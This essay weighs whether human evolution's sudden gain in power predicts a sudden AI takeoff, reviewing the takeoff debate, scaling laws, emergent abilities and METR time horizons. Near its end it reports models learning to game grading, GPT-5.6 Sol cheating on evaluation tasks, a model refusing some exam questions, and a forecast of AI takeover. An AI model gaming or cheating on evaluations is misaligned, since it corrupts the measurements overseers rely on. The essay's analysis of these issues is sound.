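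*Homo floresiensis* is harder to explain with the neuron account. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that this hominin lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, stood about a meter tall and had a brain of about 430 milliliters. It still made sophisticated tools. If its brain followed the usual primate rule, it had about as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, so something other than the number of neurons must explain the tools.

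Its ancestors may have had larger brains, which shrank along with their bodies on the island. The species could then have kept useful wiring, or traditions of toolmaking, that a larger brain had first made possible. Tattersall and colleagues don't think it belongs in *Homo*, in which case its ancestors may always have had small brains. Either way, a large brain is not necessary for making stone tools. Neither skulls nor tools can show whether a brain of that size could have managed language or arithmetic.

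*Homo naledi*, whose brain measured between 465 and 610 milliliters, lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago. In 2023, the team that discovered the species announced that *Homo naledi* had buried its dead deep in a cave and carved patterns into the walls. If they are right, complex symbolic behavior does not need a large brain, which would be strong evidence against the neuron account. But other researchers dispute both claims, and Key wrote in a 2026 review that no material culture is currently associated with the species. This evidence is too uncertain to decide between the theories.

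### Modern brains for 290,000 years before farming

People had brains of modern size by 300,000 years ago but did not farm until about 12,000 years ago. They spent 96 percent of those 300,000 years as hunter-gatherers. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew called a version of this delay the "sapient paradox", the puzzle of why people who already had modern brains took so long to do modern things.

A late mutation affecting the brain is unlikely to explain the start of farming. People in New Guinea and the Middle East developed farming independently, after their ancestors had lived apart for some 50,000 years. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had the mental ability to farm.

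The delay therefore favors the cultural account over those based on changes in the brain, but climate may also have contributed to it. Farming began in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The ice age's colder, less stable climate may have made farming impractical, however much people knew about plants. If climate was the obstacle, the delay is weaker evidence of how long the necessary knowledge took to build up.

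The change in brain size after farming began is better evidence for culture. *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that human brains shrank during this period, by more than the reduction in body size would explain, even as people settled in ever larger groups. By Tattersall and colleagues' figures, people today have brains about 11 percent smaller than those of our species before farming. Larger brains therefore don't explain why societies became so much more powerful over the last 12,000 years.

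### The answer depends on the measure

One way to compare the speed of these changes is to ask how long each measure took to double. These are rough figures for the periods in which each grew:

| Measure | Period | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 7 million to 2.1 million years ago | 16 million years |
| Brain volume | 2.1 million to 300,000 years ago | 1.1 million years |
| Steps in the most complex stone tools | Last 600,000 years | at most 440,000 years |
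| Population | Start of farming to 1800 | 1,500 years |
| Population | Since 1800 | 75 years |
| Energy use | Since 1800 | 45 years |

The first row depends on a single early skull. The population figures assume about five million people when farming began, one billion in 1800 and just over eight billion now. World energy use was perhaps 20 quintillion joules a year in 1800 and is about 600 quintillion today, roughly 20 times the energy in everyone's food.

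A different estimate of the population at the start of farming would change these figures somewhat but would not close the gap. Since 1800, population has been doubling about 15,000 times as fast as brain volume did when it was growing rapidly.

Science also came late. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes a count of outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields, which began to rise only with the scientific revolution a few centuries ago. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding concludes that most of the gap in knowledge and technology between us and chimpanzees emerged through culture between the time of early humans and today, rather than soon after our ancestors split from theirs.

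How sudden the change looks also depends on how precisely we can date it. Weber points out that the last century of computing was a series of small advances, but an archaeologist 40,000 years from now would probably see one giant leap. The same could be true of hand axes, whose first appearance we can date only to within tens of thousands of years.

Yearly records of industry show growth speeding up over decades as people improved engines, mines and factories. Measuring human brains would not have helped anyone predict that growth.

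## Whether a jump in evolution predicts a jump in AI

Human brains grew over two million years, but most of the gain in human power came long after they had stopped growing. Some AI researchers take this as a warning that minds can improve steadily for a long time with little effect and then transform the world. Others think humans gained power suddenly for reasons that are specific to evolution and don't apply to AI developers.

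### The case that AI will cross a threshold too

The most detailed argument of this kind is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answers people who expect diminishing returns, with each further gain in intelligence requiring perhaps ten times as much work as the last. Human evolution doesn't fit that pattern. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and the brain had to become only about four times as large, not a hundred times.

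Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favor using less energy, and brains would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he infers that better wiring made extra brain tissue more valuable. Better algorithms could likewise make extra hardware more valuable to an AI.

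This is good evidence against steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, but weaker evidence about returns beyond that level. Human brains have shrunk since the end of the last ice age, and Yudkowsky accepts that the returns may have leveled off recently. He also admits that the argument doesn't quantify how much a larger brain increases ability.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put more weight on size in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts and that ours contain no special module for engineering, and they describe the human brain as "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". It improved in small steps, but an enormous gap in ability still opened between the two species.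 They conclude that intelligence has at least one threshold effect and that AI probably has one too.

They don't claim to know what the human threshold was. It might have been communication, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough before any of them became useful. An AI might be missing only long-term memory, for example, and improve dramatically once it had that.

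It is unclear how large a change "slightly upgraded" has to cover. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees were "almost certainly algorithmic". He reasoned that evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so humans would have appeared much sooner if a bigger brain had been enough.

Recent AI history also counts against a threshold based on size alone. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and that GPT-4, four years later, had about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is more than a 1,000-fold increase, equivalent to multiplying by the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size five or six times. The models became far more useful, but none of these increases put one model as far ahead of the others as humans are ahead of chimpanzees.

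### What nuclear fission can and can't illustrate

Yudkowsky uses a nuclear reaction to show how a small change can have a huge effect. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If k is below 1, a single neutron leads to a total, counting itself, of

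1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

The total is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k is above 1, every generation is larger than the last, and the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Adding uranium raises k smoothly past 1, and the individual neutrons don't change when k crosses that point.

The first artificial reaction of this kind took place in Chicago on December 2, 1942, with k at 1.0006. It doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when Enrico Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of other atoms. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An increase in k of well under one percent would therefore have made the reaction grow 1,200 times as fast.

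Fermi was safe because he understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of uranium would take the pile past the threshold. Yudkowsky worries that nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI.

Someone who measured only the pile's output would have had some warning, and more of it if k rose in smaller steps. As k goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the total rises from 2 neutrons to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. At the next step, k reaches 1 and the total grows without limit. With steps of 0.01 near the end, they would first have seen the total climb to 100.

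Yudkowsky uses k for how much further improvement each improvement in an AI makes possible. If k is below 1, self-improvement gradually stops. If it is slightly above 1, AI grows the way the world economy does. If it is far above 1 and each round is quick, he calls the result an intelligence explosion. He says he isn't arguing by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. Humans could use what they learned to build farms and laboratories but never to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI might be able to redesign itself.

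AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate everything else. The group would take the argument more seriously if someone measured the quantities involved and found that they implied explosive growth.

Another problem with applying the fission analogy to our ancestors is that a large brain doesn't produce a larger one in the way a neutron produces more neutrons. Inventions do lead to more inventions, and the formula above also gives the average length of a chain of copying. Fission is therefore a better model of how culture could take off than of how one ape could become much smarter than another.

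### What evolution was selecting for

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a sudden takeoff, but still a weak one. Natural selection favors individuals who have more surviving children in the short run. It doesn't favor an ape for being slightly better at science, or favor it much for passing on what it knows. Chimpanzees may therefore be nearly useless at science because evolution never selected for it, rather than because a brain like theirs couldn't have done better. Humans then became good at science as a side effect of other changes, so the improvement looked sudden.

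AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they would make the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee as useful as they could, and the result would look nothing like a real chimpanzee. Christiano thought such a system would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage if it had appeared in 2018. More capable systems would then arrive in a world that AI had already changed.

AI Impacts argues by the same reasoning that agents with chimpanzee-sized brains could probably be humanlike but somewhat less capable. It adds that humans may not have been unusually far ahead of earlier hominins in what evolution did select for, which was short-term physical and social success. There is some support for this, since the human population was still small when farming began, long after brains had reached modern size.

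Christiano argues that, in general, a slightly worse version of something is easier to build and usually has almost as much impact. The history of technology mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in which one advance put an important measure more than ten years ahead of its trend, although it had not finished looking. It also knows of no reason why developers would suddenly be able to get outsized results from more hardware, unless something else had changed suddenly first.

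So far, AI has developed more as Christiano expected than as the chimpanzee comparison would suggest. Companies sold models that wrote text and code while those models still had large gaps in their abilities. This doesn't rule out a later threshold, but it shows that an AI can be very useful while still far from matching humans overall.

### Would simple changes have given chimpanzees culture?

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply. He gave a 50 percent probability that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent probability that AI developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful.

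Ngo considered several reasons why other animals have so little culture. One is that culture might not be very useful until an animal has other skills, as the models of copying fidelity suggest. He thought there was a 40 percent chance that this was the main reason, and a 15 percent chance that it was the complexity of cultural skills. Either reason would make a sudden gain more likely in AI too, because an AI could improve rapidly once it had the other skills.

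The remaining 45 percent went to the explanation that evolution is bad at selecting for skills that take more than one animal. This explanation best fits Christiano's reply. For example, speech is useless without a listener, and the listener needs some reason to trust the speaker. Ngo wasn't fully convinced, since many animals have evolved to help each other despite similar obstacles.

Ngo was also skeptical that developers would do much better than evolution. He doubted that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. Much of the AI field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. If developers overlook a good idea for years while computers keep improving, they may have far more compute to use it with when they find it.

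One commenter pointed out that if Christiano needs both answers to be yes, and the two are independent, his reply has only a 15 percent chance of being right (0.5 × 0.3). Ngo didn't accept that conclusion because he thought the questions had become so detailed that they might no longer capture the original disagreement. He moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought Ngo was asking the wrong questions. He argued that because humans exist, there must have been fairly simple changes that gave apes more culture. To him, the important question was whether evolution was selecting for culture, not how skillfully it searched. Shah imagined studying physics for years, then taking up abstract algebra to understand relativity better and learning it quickly because of all that practice. A graph of his algebra skill would show a jump and a graph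 of his physics skill would not, but nobody would say he had overlooked algebra, since he had been trying to learn physics.

Shah therefore expected steady progress even from developers who searched as blindly as evolution does, as long as they kept choosing the most useful systems. Ngo proposed a thought experiment to isolate the disagreement. Suppose someone bred monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seemed closest to building a technological civilization. Shah thought their progress would be much smoother than ours was, while Ngo leaned slightly toward thinking it would be about as abrupt.

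No one can run that experiment, but Shah's point about the target seems right, with the limitation that developers may not be able to train for what they want. Ngo gives the example of GPT-3, which its developers trained to predict text while hoping it would also gain broader skills. If developers train AI for whatever is easy to measure, its most valuable results could again be side effects.

However, developers can also select after training. Within months, they test finished models, sell the useful ones and decide what to train next. A side effect would surprise them as much as science would have surprised an observer of early apes only if it were almost absent from one generation of models and very strong in the next, or if nobody had thought to test for it.

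### Yudkowsky's answer to Christiano

Yudkowsky's answer is in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on Christiano's essay and the discussion that followed. He argues that chimpanzees are useless for building a nuclear plant because their intelligence isn't general. Building one takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and evolution never selected any animal for skill in all of these. It selected humans for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the same brains turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering.

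Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to an ape can open up many fields at once. In his view, Christiano has shown that AI might develop differently, but not that it will. Christiano then relies on the assumption that progress is normally smooth, which Yudkowsky considers an argument from ignorance.

Christiano's reply doesn't answer the point about genes. A different target of selection could explain why evolution reached general intelligence so late, but not how a small genetic change could have such broad effects. However, the genetic change may not have produced these effects alone. People had modern-sized brains long before they had metallurgy, let alone nuclear engineering. Their genes made it possible to learn these subjects, but many generations of people had to develop them first.

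Yudkowsky also argues that a system can have 95 percent of the technology and less than 10 percent of the impact. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95 percent of our "brain tech" but far less than 10 percent of our effect on the environment. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their successful airplane weren't airplanes that flew 80 percent slower. The first version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was impressive, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods.

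AlphaFold is a good example because it is judged by whether biologists can rely on its predictions, a measure people cared about in advance. His Amazon example is weaker. He asks where to find an earlier company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, but that only shows that one company can win most of a market. Online shopping could have grown just as steadily if a rival had won. The possibility of one winner still matters for AI, since a narrow technical lead could leave one developer with most of the power even if the technology improved smoothly.

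The two men disagree partly because they measure takeoff differently. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky argued that no such four-year doubling would come first, because he expected regulation and slow adoption to keep early AI from having much economic effect. Faster vaccine design, for instance, helps little when most of the delay is bureaucratic. He thought growth might stay near 5 percent a year until an AI became powerful enough to bypass human institutions. On that view, economic statistics could look ordinary while AI was improving rapidly.

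He does concede that AI's generality should follow a somewhat different curve from our ancestors', because developers are now trying to build general systems. He described GPT-3 as shallower than a chimpanzee but able to do a wider range of things than an animal at a comparable stage.

### Did culture simply remove an obstacle that AI never had?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) accepts that humans gained abilities suddenly but thinks the cause doesn't apply to AI. Pope argues that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so its species can keep an improvement only by changing its genes a little each generation. Once people could pass on what they had learned, their knowledge started to build up at something closer to the speed of learning.

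By his rough calculation, if a brain updates itself twice a second for a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture would move about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The exact figure means little because brain updates and genetic changes aren't comparable units, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

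AI developers spend most of their compute on training one large model, which starts with a huge record of what people already know. They don't train a billion small models, delete them all, and then slightly adjust the design. Pope points to experiments with nested learning in which the inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much compute as the outer one, and later researchers could remove most of the inner compute without losing much performance.

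Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which wastes some earlier learning. But each model uses much more compute than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as the last, reusing all the earlier compute perfectly would add only about 11 percent (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on). That is far less than people gained when culture gave them access to earlier generations' learning.

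Pope was responding to Soares, who coined the phrase "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI will at some point become skilled in fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. Humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineers, and we soon used machines to surpass other animals in speed, altitude and the weight we can carry. Soares expects the AI's abilities to carry over to new fields better than its alignment, meaning how well it keeps to the goals its developers intended.

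Soares mentions the objection that culture explains the human gain and can't produce another like it, but declines to argue it there. Pope's essay later won the $50,000 first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. The essay also drew several replies.

One objection is that other animals already get around the genetic obstacle by imitating their parents and, in some species, teaching their young. If passing on knowledge brought such large benefits, it's odd that no species evolved to exploit them sooner. Perhaps our ancestors lacked a particular first idea or practice that made further culture worthwhile, and they could have found it suddenly. Pope answers that animal traditions give each generation a fixed head start, while human culture keeps growing, so each generation starts further ahead than the last.

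That answer fits the finding that bees and chimpanzees can preserve a skill they couldn't invent but don't seem to keep building on it. But Pope still has to explain why only humans have a tradition that keeps growing. His account of what culture did is more convincing than his claim to know exactly what started it.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse* (2025) that progress takes more than transmitting ideas, because people also have to discard the bad ones and build on the rest. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense. An AI can improve in a similar way by playing chess against itself, but the rules of chess determine who won, and law and military strategy have no equivalent rules.

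Byrnes thought that publicly available models in January 2025 could not do this to any significant degree, because what they worked out in one conversation didn't permanently change what they knew. He also noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. But in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. A computer can check each step of such a proof, however, so the result is weaker evidence about fields where the AI would have to judge its own ideas.

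If Byrnes is right, AI has learned from human culture without yet fully taking part in producing it, and the larger gain may still be to come. Pope agrees that an AI can improve by generating many answers, picking out the better ones and training on them. He expects this to stop working in most fields once the AI can no longer tell which answers are better. Byrnes replies that human judgment improves with practice, even where there is no outside check on it.

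Pope thinks AI systems could cause a fast takeoff by doing AI research or by gathering new data much faster than people can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, and thinks we would learn more about these two routes from experiments on existing systems than from our ancestors.

### Can the human gain happen twice?

Humans may have made some gains that can only be made once. Vinding gives the example of going from no physics to a theory that predicts the motion of the planets. Later theories can only make those predictions somewhat better. An AI might know far more than we do without being as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees, since we already understand physics, economics and the limits of computation in general terms.

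Yudkowsky considered a similar objection in 2013. He was willing to believe that our ancestors crossed thresholds, but doubted that such a young species had crossed all of them. Humans share knowledge slowly and imperfectly through speech and writing. If people could copy a skill directly from one brain to another, or make a thousand copies of Einstein, they might benefit far more from sharing knowledge than they do now.

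He admits that a society might gain more by starting to share 1 percent of what it learns than by later going from 1 percent to 99. But large gains still followed the printing press, which came long after speech and writing. Vinding is right that gravity can be discovered only once, but that doesn't show that the remaining discoveries are minor or will come slowly.

### How much the human case should change a forecast

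Christiano and Pope both suggest a way to put the disagreement into numbers. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 percent belief that minds of all kinds tend to improve suddenly. If they do, a sudden human gain was to be expected. How far the human example should raise that belief then depends on how likely such a gain would have been anyway, because of the way evolution works. The updated belief is

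0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q),

where q is the chance that humans would have gained suddenly even without any such general tendency.

| Chance of a sudden human gain anyway (q) | Updated belief in a general tendency |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 92% |

In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Pope puts himself in the first row and Soares near the last. Mowshowitz argues that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, everyone would treat that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, so the sudden gain that did occur must be some evidence for sudden progress. Pope replies that such a gradual history would contradict nearly everything he believes about how learning processes gain abilities.

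Mowshowitz is right unless q is exactly 100 percent, and no one should be that confident about why chimpanzees never began accumulating knowledge. But q is probably high, because evolution wasn't selecting for science, and cultural learning is so much faster than genetic change that some acceleration was likely once knowledge began to build up. If q is at least 50 percent, which seems reasonable, the human example should at most double the odds that AI will improve suddenly, an effect that evidence from AI itself could easily outweigh.

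Human evolution shows that general intelligence is possible and that small changes can eventually have enormous consequences, but not where any threshold lies for AI or that a developer would cross it in one step.

### Smooth progress can still be fast

Christiano did not intend the case against a jump as a reason to expect plenty of time, though people sometimes treat it as one. At 3 percent annual growth, world output doubles in about 23 years. His "slow" takeoff includes a doubling in four years, or growth of about 19 percent a year, followed by even faster growth. Ngo remarked that even this was much faster than any mainstream forecast, so the two sides had more in common with each other than with most economists.

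Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a bacterial colony that doubles every hour and fills its dish after 48 hours. It covers half the dish at hour 47 but only about a thousandth of it at hour 38, so anyone who waits until the colony is easy to see has only a few hours left, even though the growth is regular. They also say that their main conclusion, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff, but a possible threshold is a reason to act earlier.

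Christiano has since become more worried about how little time may remain. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He was concerned that training rewards AI models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. They could keep improving at that without a sudden jump in ability.

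## Whether larger AI models improve smoothly or suddenly

Human intelligence evolved only once, so it is hard to settle how sudden that change had to be. We have much better evidence about AI, because developers have trained models of many sizes and tested them on the same tasks. This evidence is still easy to misread, because the same models can seem to improve smoothly on one graph and suddenly on another.

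### What a scaling law measures

A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its error, or "loss", is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law when developers add parameters, data or compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known version in 2022:

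loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and 1.69 is the floor. The formula gives these results:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 2.68 | 7% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 | 11% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14% |
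| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16% |

Each row represents about 100 times as much training compute as the one above. The gains shrink, but there are no jumps. Researchers who later refitted the data got somewhat different constants but the same kind of curve. Such curves are accurate enough to plan with. OpenAI, for example, predicted GPT-4's loss from models that used at most 1/10,000 of its compute.

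But loss is an average, so it can hide a sudden gain. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives to the right answers suddenly rises from 1 percent to 99 percent. Its loss falls by ln(99)/10,000, or about 0.0005. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters in the table lowers loss by about 500 times as much, so nobody watching the loss curve would notice that the model had learned arithmetic.

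In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that the whole curve of improvement might consist of sudden jumps. If models learn many small skills, starting with the most common, each skill can appear abruptly while overall performance follows a smooth power law.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes. The version with 13 billion parameters solved less than 10 percent of three-digit addition problems, and the version with 175 billion solved about 80 percent.

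Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain amount of training compute, and then improved quickly.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When the researchers instead measured how far GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems were from the correct ones, the scores improved smoothly with model size. Small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic also beat chance when the researchers tested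 them on enough problems.

This explains the arithmetic results convincingly, but it may not explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores on some tests stay at chance until a model's loss falls below a certain level, even with a smoother scoring rule. It is also much easier to find a smooth measure after an ability has appeared than to know beforehand which measure to watch.

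### Fifty steps in a row

A longer version of the earlier 20-step example shows how both sides could be right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a 50-step task with probability p^50.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Longest task with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
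| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

An improvement from 90 to 99.9 percent accuracy on single steps sounds modest, but it can turn a system that is useless for tasks with many steps into a dependable one.

So the jump depends on the measure, but the measure that shows it is often the one users care about. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is no use to the customer, even if the other digits are right. Partial credit is more useful to forecasters, because it shows progress before models can complete the whole task. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The win shocked the world, but researchers could plot afterward how the methods behind it had been improving before the match.

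The calculation also shows how abrupt such a gain should be. If each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last, starting from 10 percent, the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 0.5 percent to 8, 28, 53 and then 73 percent. This rise is steep, but anyone testing each model would have had some warning. A 500-step task would follow much the same sequence three or four models later, so longer tasks become possible later but no more abruptly. For a model to go from almost never finishing to nearly always finishing in one release, the error rate per step would have to fall by a factor of roughly 50 or 100 at once.

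The steps of a real task are not independent. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and the necessary facts, then had them carry out long series of simple steps. Many models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because having their own earlier mistakes in the input made new ones more likely. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect.

### Models that are right 97 percent of the time

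The best current models still make occasional mistakes on easy questions, so they fail more often when every answer has to be right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question, for example, was to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single try. When they tried each question four times, they got all 16 answers in a group right for an average of 86 percent of the groups.

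Small differences between models grew in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, though a few of those points came from Claude refusing to answer.

If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, the formula would predict much worse results:

| Model | Single tries | Predicted for 16 in a row | Actual |
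|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

The models do better than predicted because their errors are concentrated in questions they repeatedly get wrong. Multiplying probabilities therefore exaggerates how fast reliability falls. But a model that fails one variant every time often gets the other three right every time, so it isn't simply missing the skill.

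The models' weaknesses also differ from ours. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among people's best tasks and among the models' worst. This makes it hard to place a model on a line from chimpanzee to human.

The exam makes models look less reliable than they usually are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. People correctly answered 91 percent of the questions they were given, and nobody asked them to answer each one repeatedly.

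### Sudden gains during training

Abilities can also appear suddenly while a single model is training. In 2025 Yiyou Sun and colleagues trained a model on families of programming problems that it had never solved in many attempts. Its reward stayed near zero for a long time, then climbed abruptly until the model solved nearly all of the problems. To get learning started, the researchers first gave the model partial credit for programs that passed some of the tests.

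Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues found a milder version the same year when they trained small models on invented biographies. The models first learned which answers were common overall, then stopped improving for a while, and only later learned facts about each person. During the pause, the models developed the internal mechanisms for recalling those facts.

Chance can also make improvement look sudden. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times at each size, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. On some tasks, the runs split into two groups, those that had learned the rule and those that hadn't. The share of successful runs changed gradually with size, but a graph with only one run per size could show a sudden jump. Developers usually train their largest model only once, so they can't easily tell whether an improvement came from size or luck.

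These experiments show that learning can be sudden, at least for narrow tasks, but not that many abilities appear together, which a jump like the one from apes to humans would require.

### How long a task AI can complete

The step-by-step calculation suggests that the length of task a model can complete is a better measure of progress than its success on any particular task. Cutting the per-step error rate to a tenth makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long, so task length can grow steadily while success on a particular task rises suddenly.

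METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a measure of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The AI's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, measured in human working time rather than the AI's.

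Task lengths have grown roughly exponentially. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. Those rates amount to about 3.6-fold and sevenfold growth a year. But METR's older set of tasks gives a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so the size of the speedup depends partly on which tasks METR uses.

METR also fits an 80 percent horizon, for people who need more reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both for recent models:

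| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks twice as long as GPT-5.2 could with 50 percent reliability, but almost the same length with 80 percent reliability, so whether it was a leap depends on the reliability you need. Its 50 percent time horizon is also very uncertain, with an estimate of 12 hours and a 95 percent interval of 5 to 61 hours.

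As on the exam, failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 passed all six runs on about a third of tasks and failed all six on about another third. If it had even odds on each run, it would have passed all six on fewer than 2 percent of tasks.

The measure has since become less reliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. If a model's measured horizon jumps, it could now be hard to tell whether the model became more capable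 or found a new way to cheat.

Forecasts of the trend differ too. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, uses a large share of computing budgets. But METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, according to Globaia, found no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months and a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions.

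### A change of slope in 2024

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together. A model is rated higher for doing well on tests where other strong models do poorly. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

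Among ordinary language models, the record rose by about 6 points a year. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models also starts 4.7 points above the line for the others on that release date, a one-time jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Even a "moderate" jump, as AI Impacts defines it, equals at least ten years of progress.

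Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar speedup in three of four measures: the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests. Two straight lines predicted later results best, but several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the change may have been more gradual. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI had put the index's speedup in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

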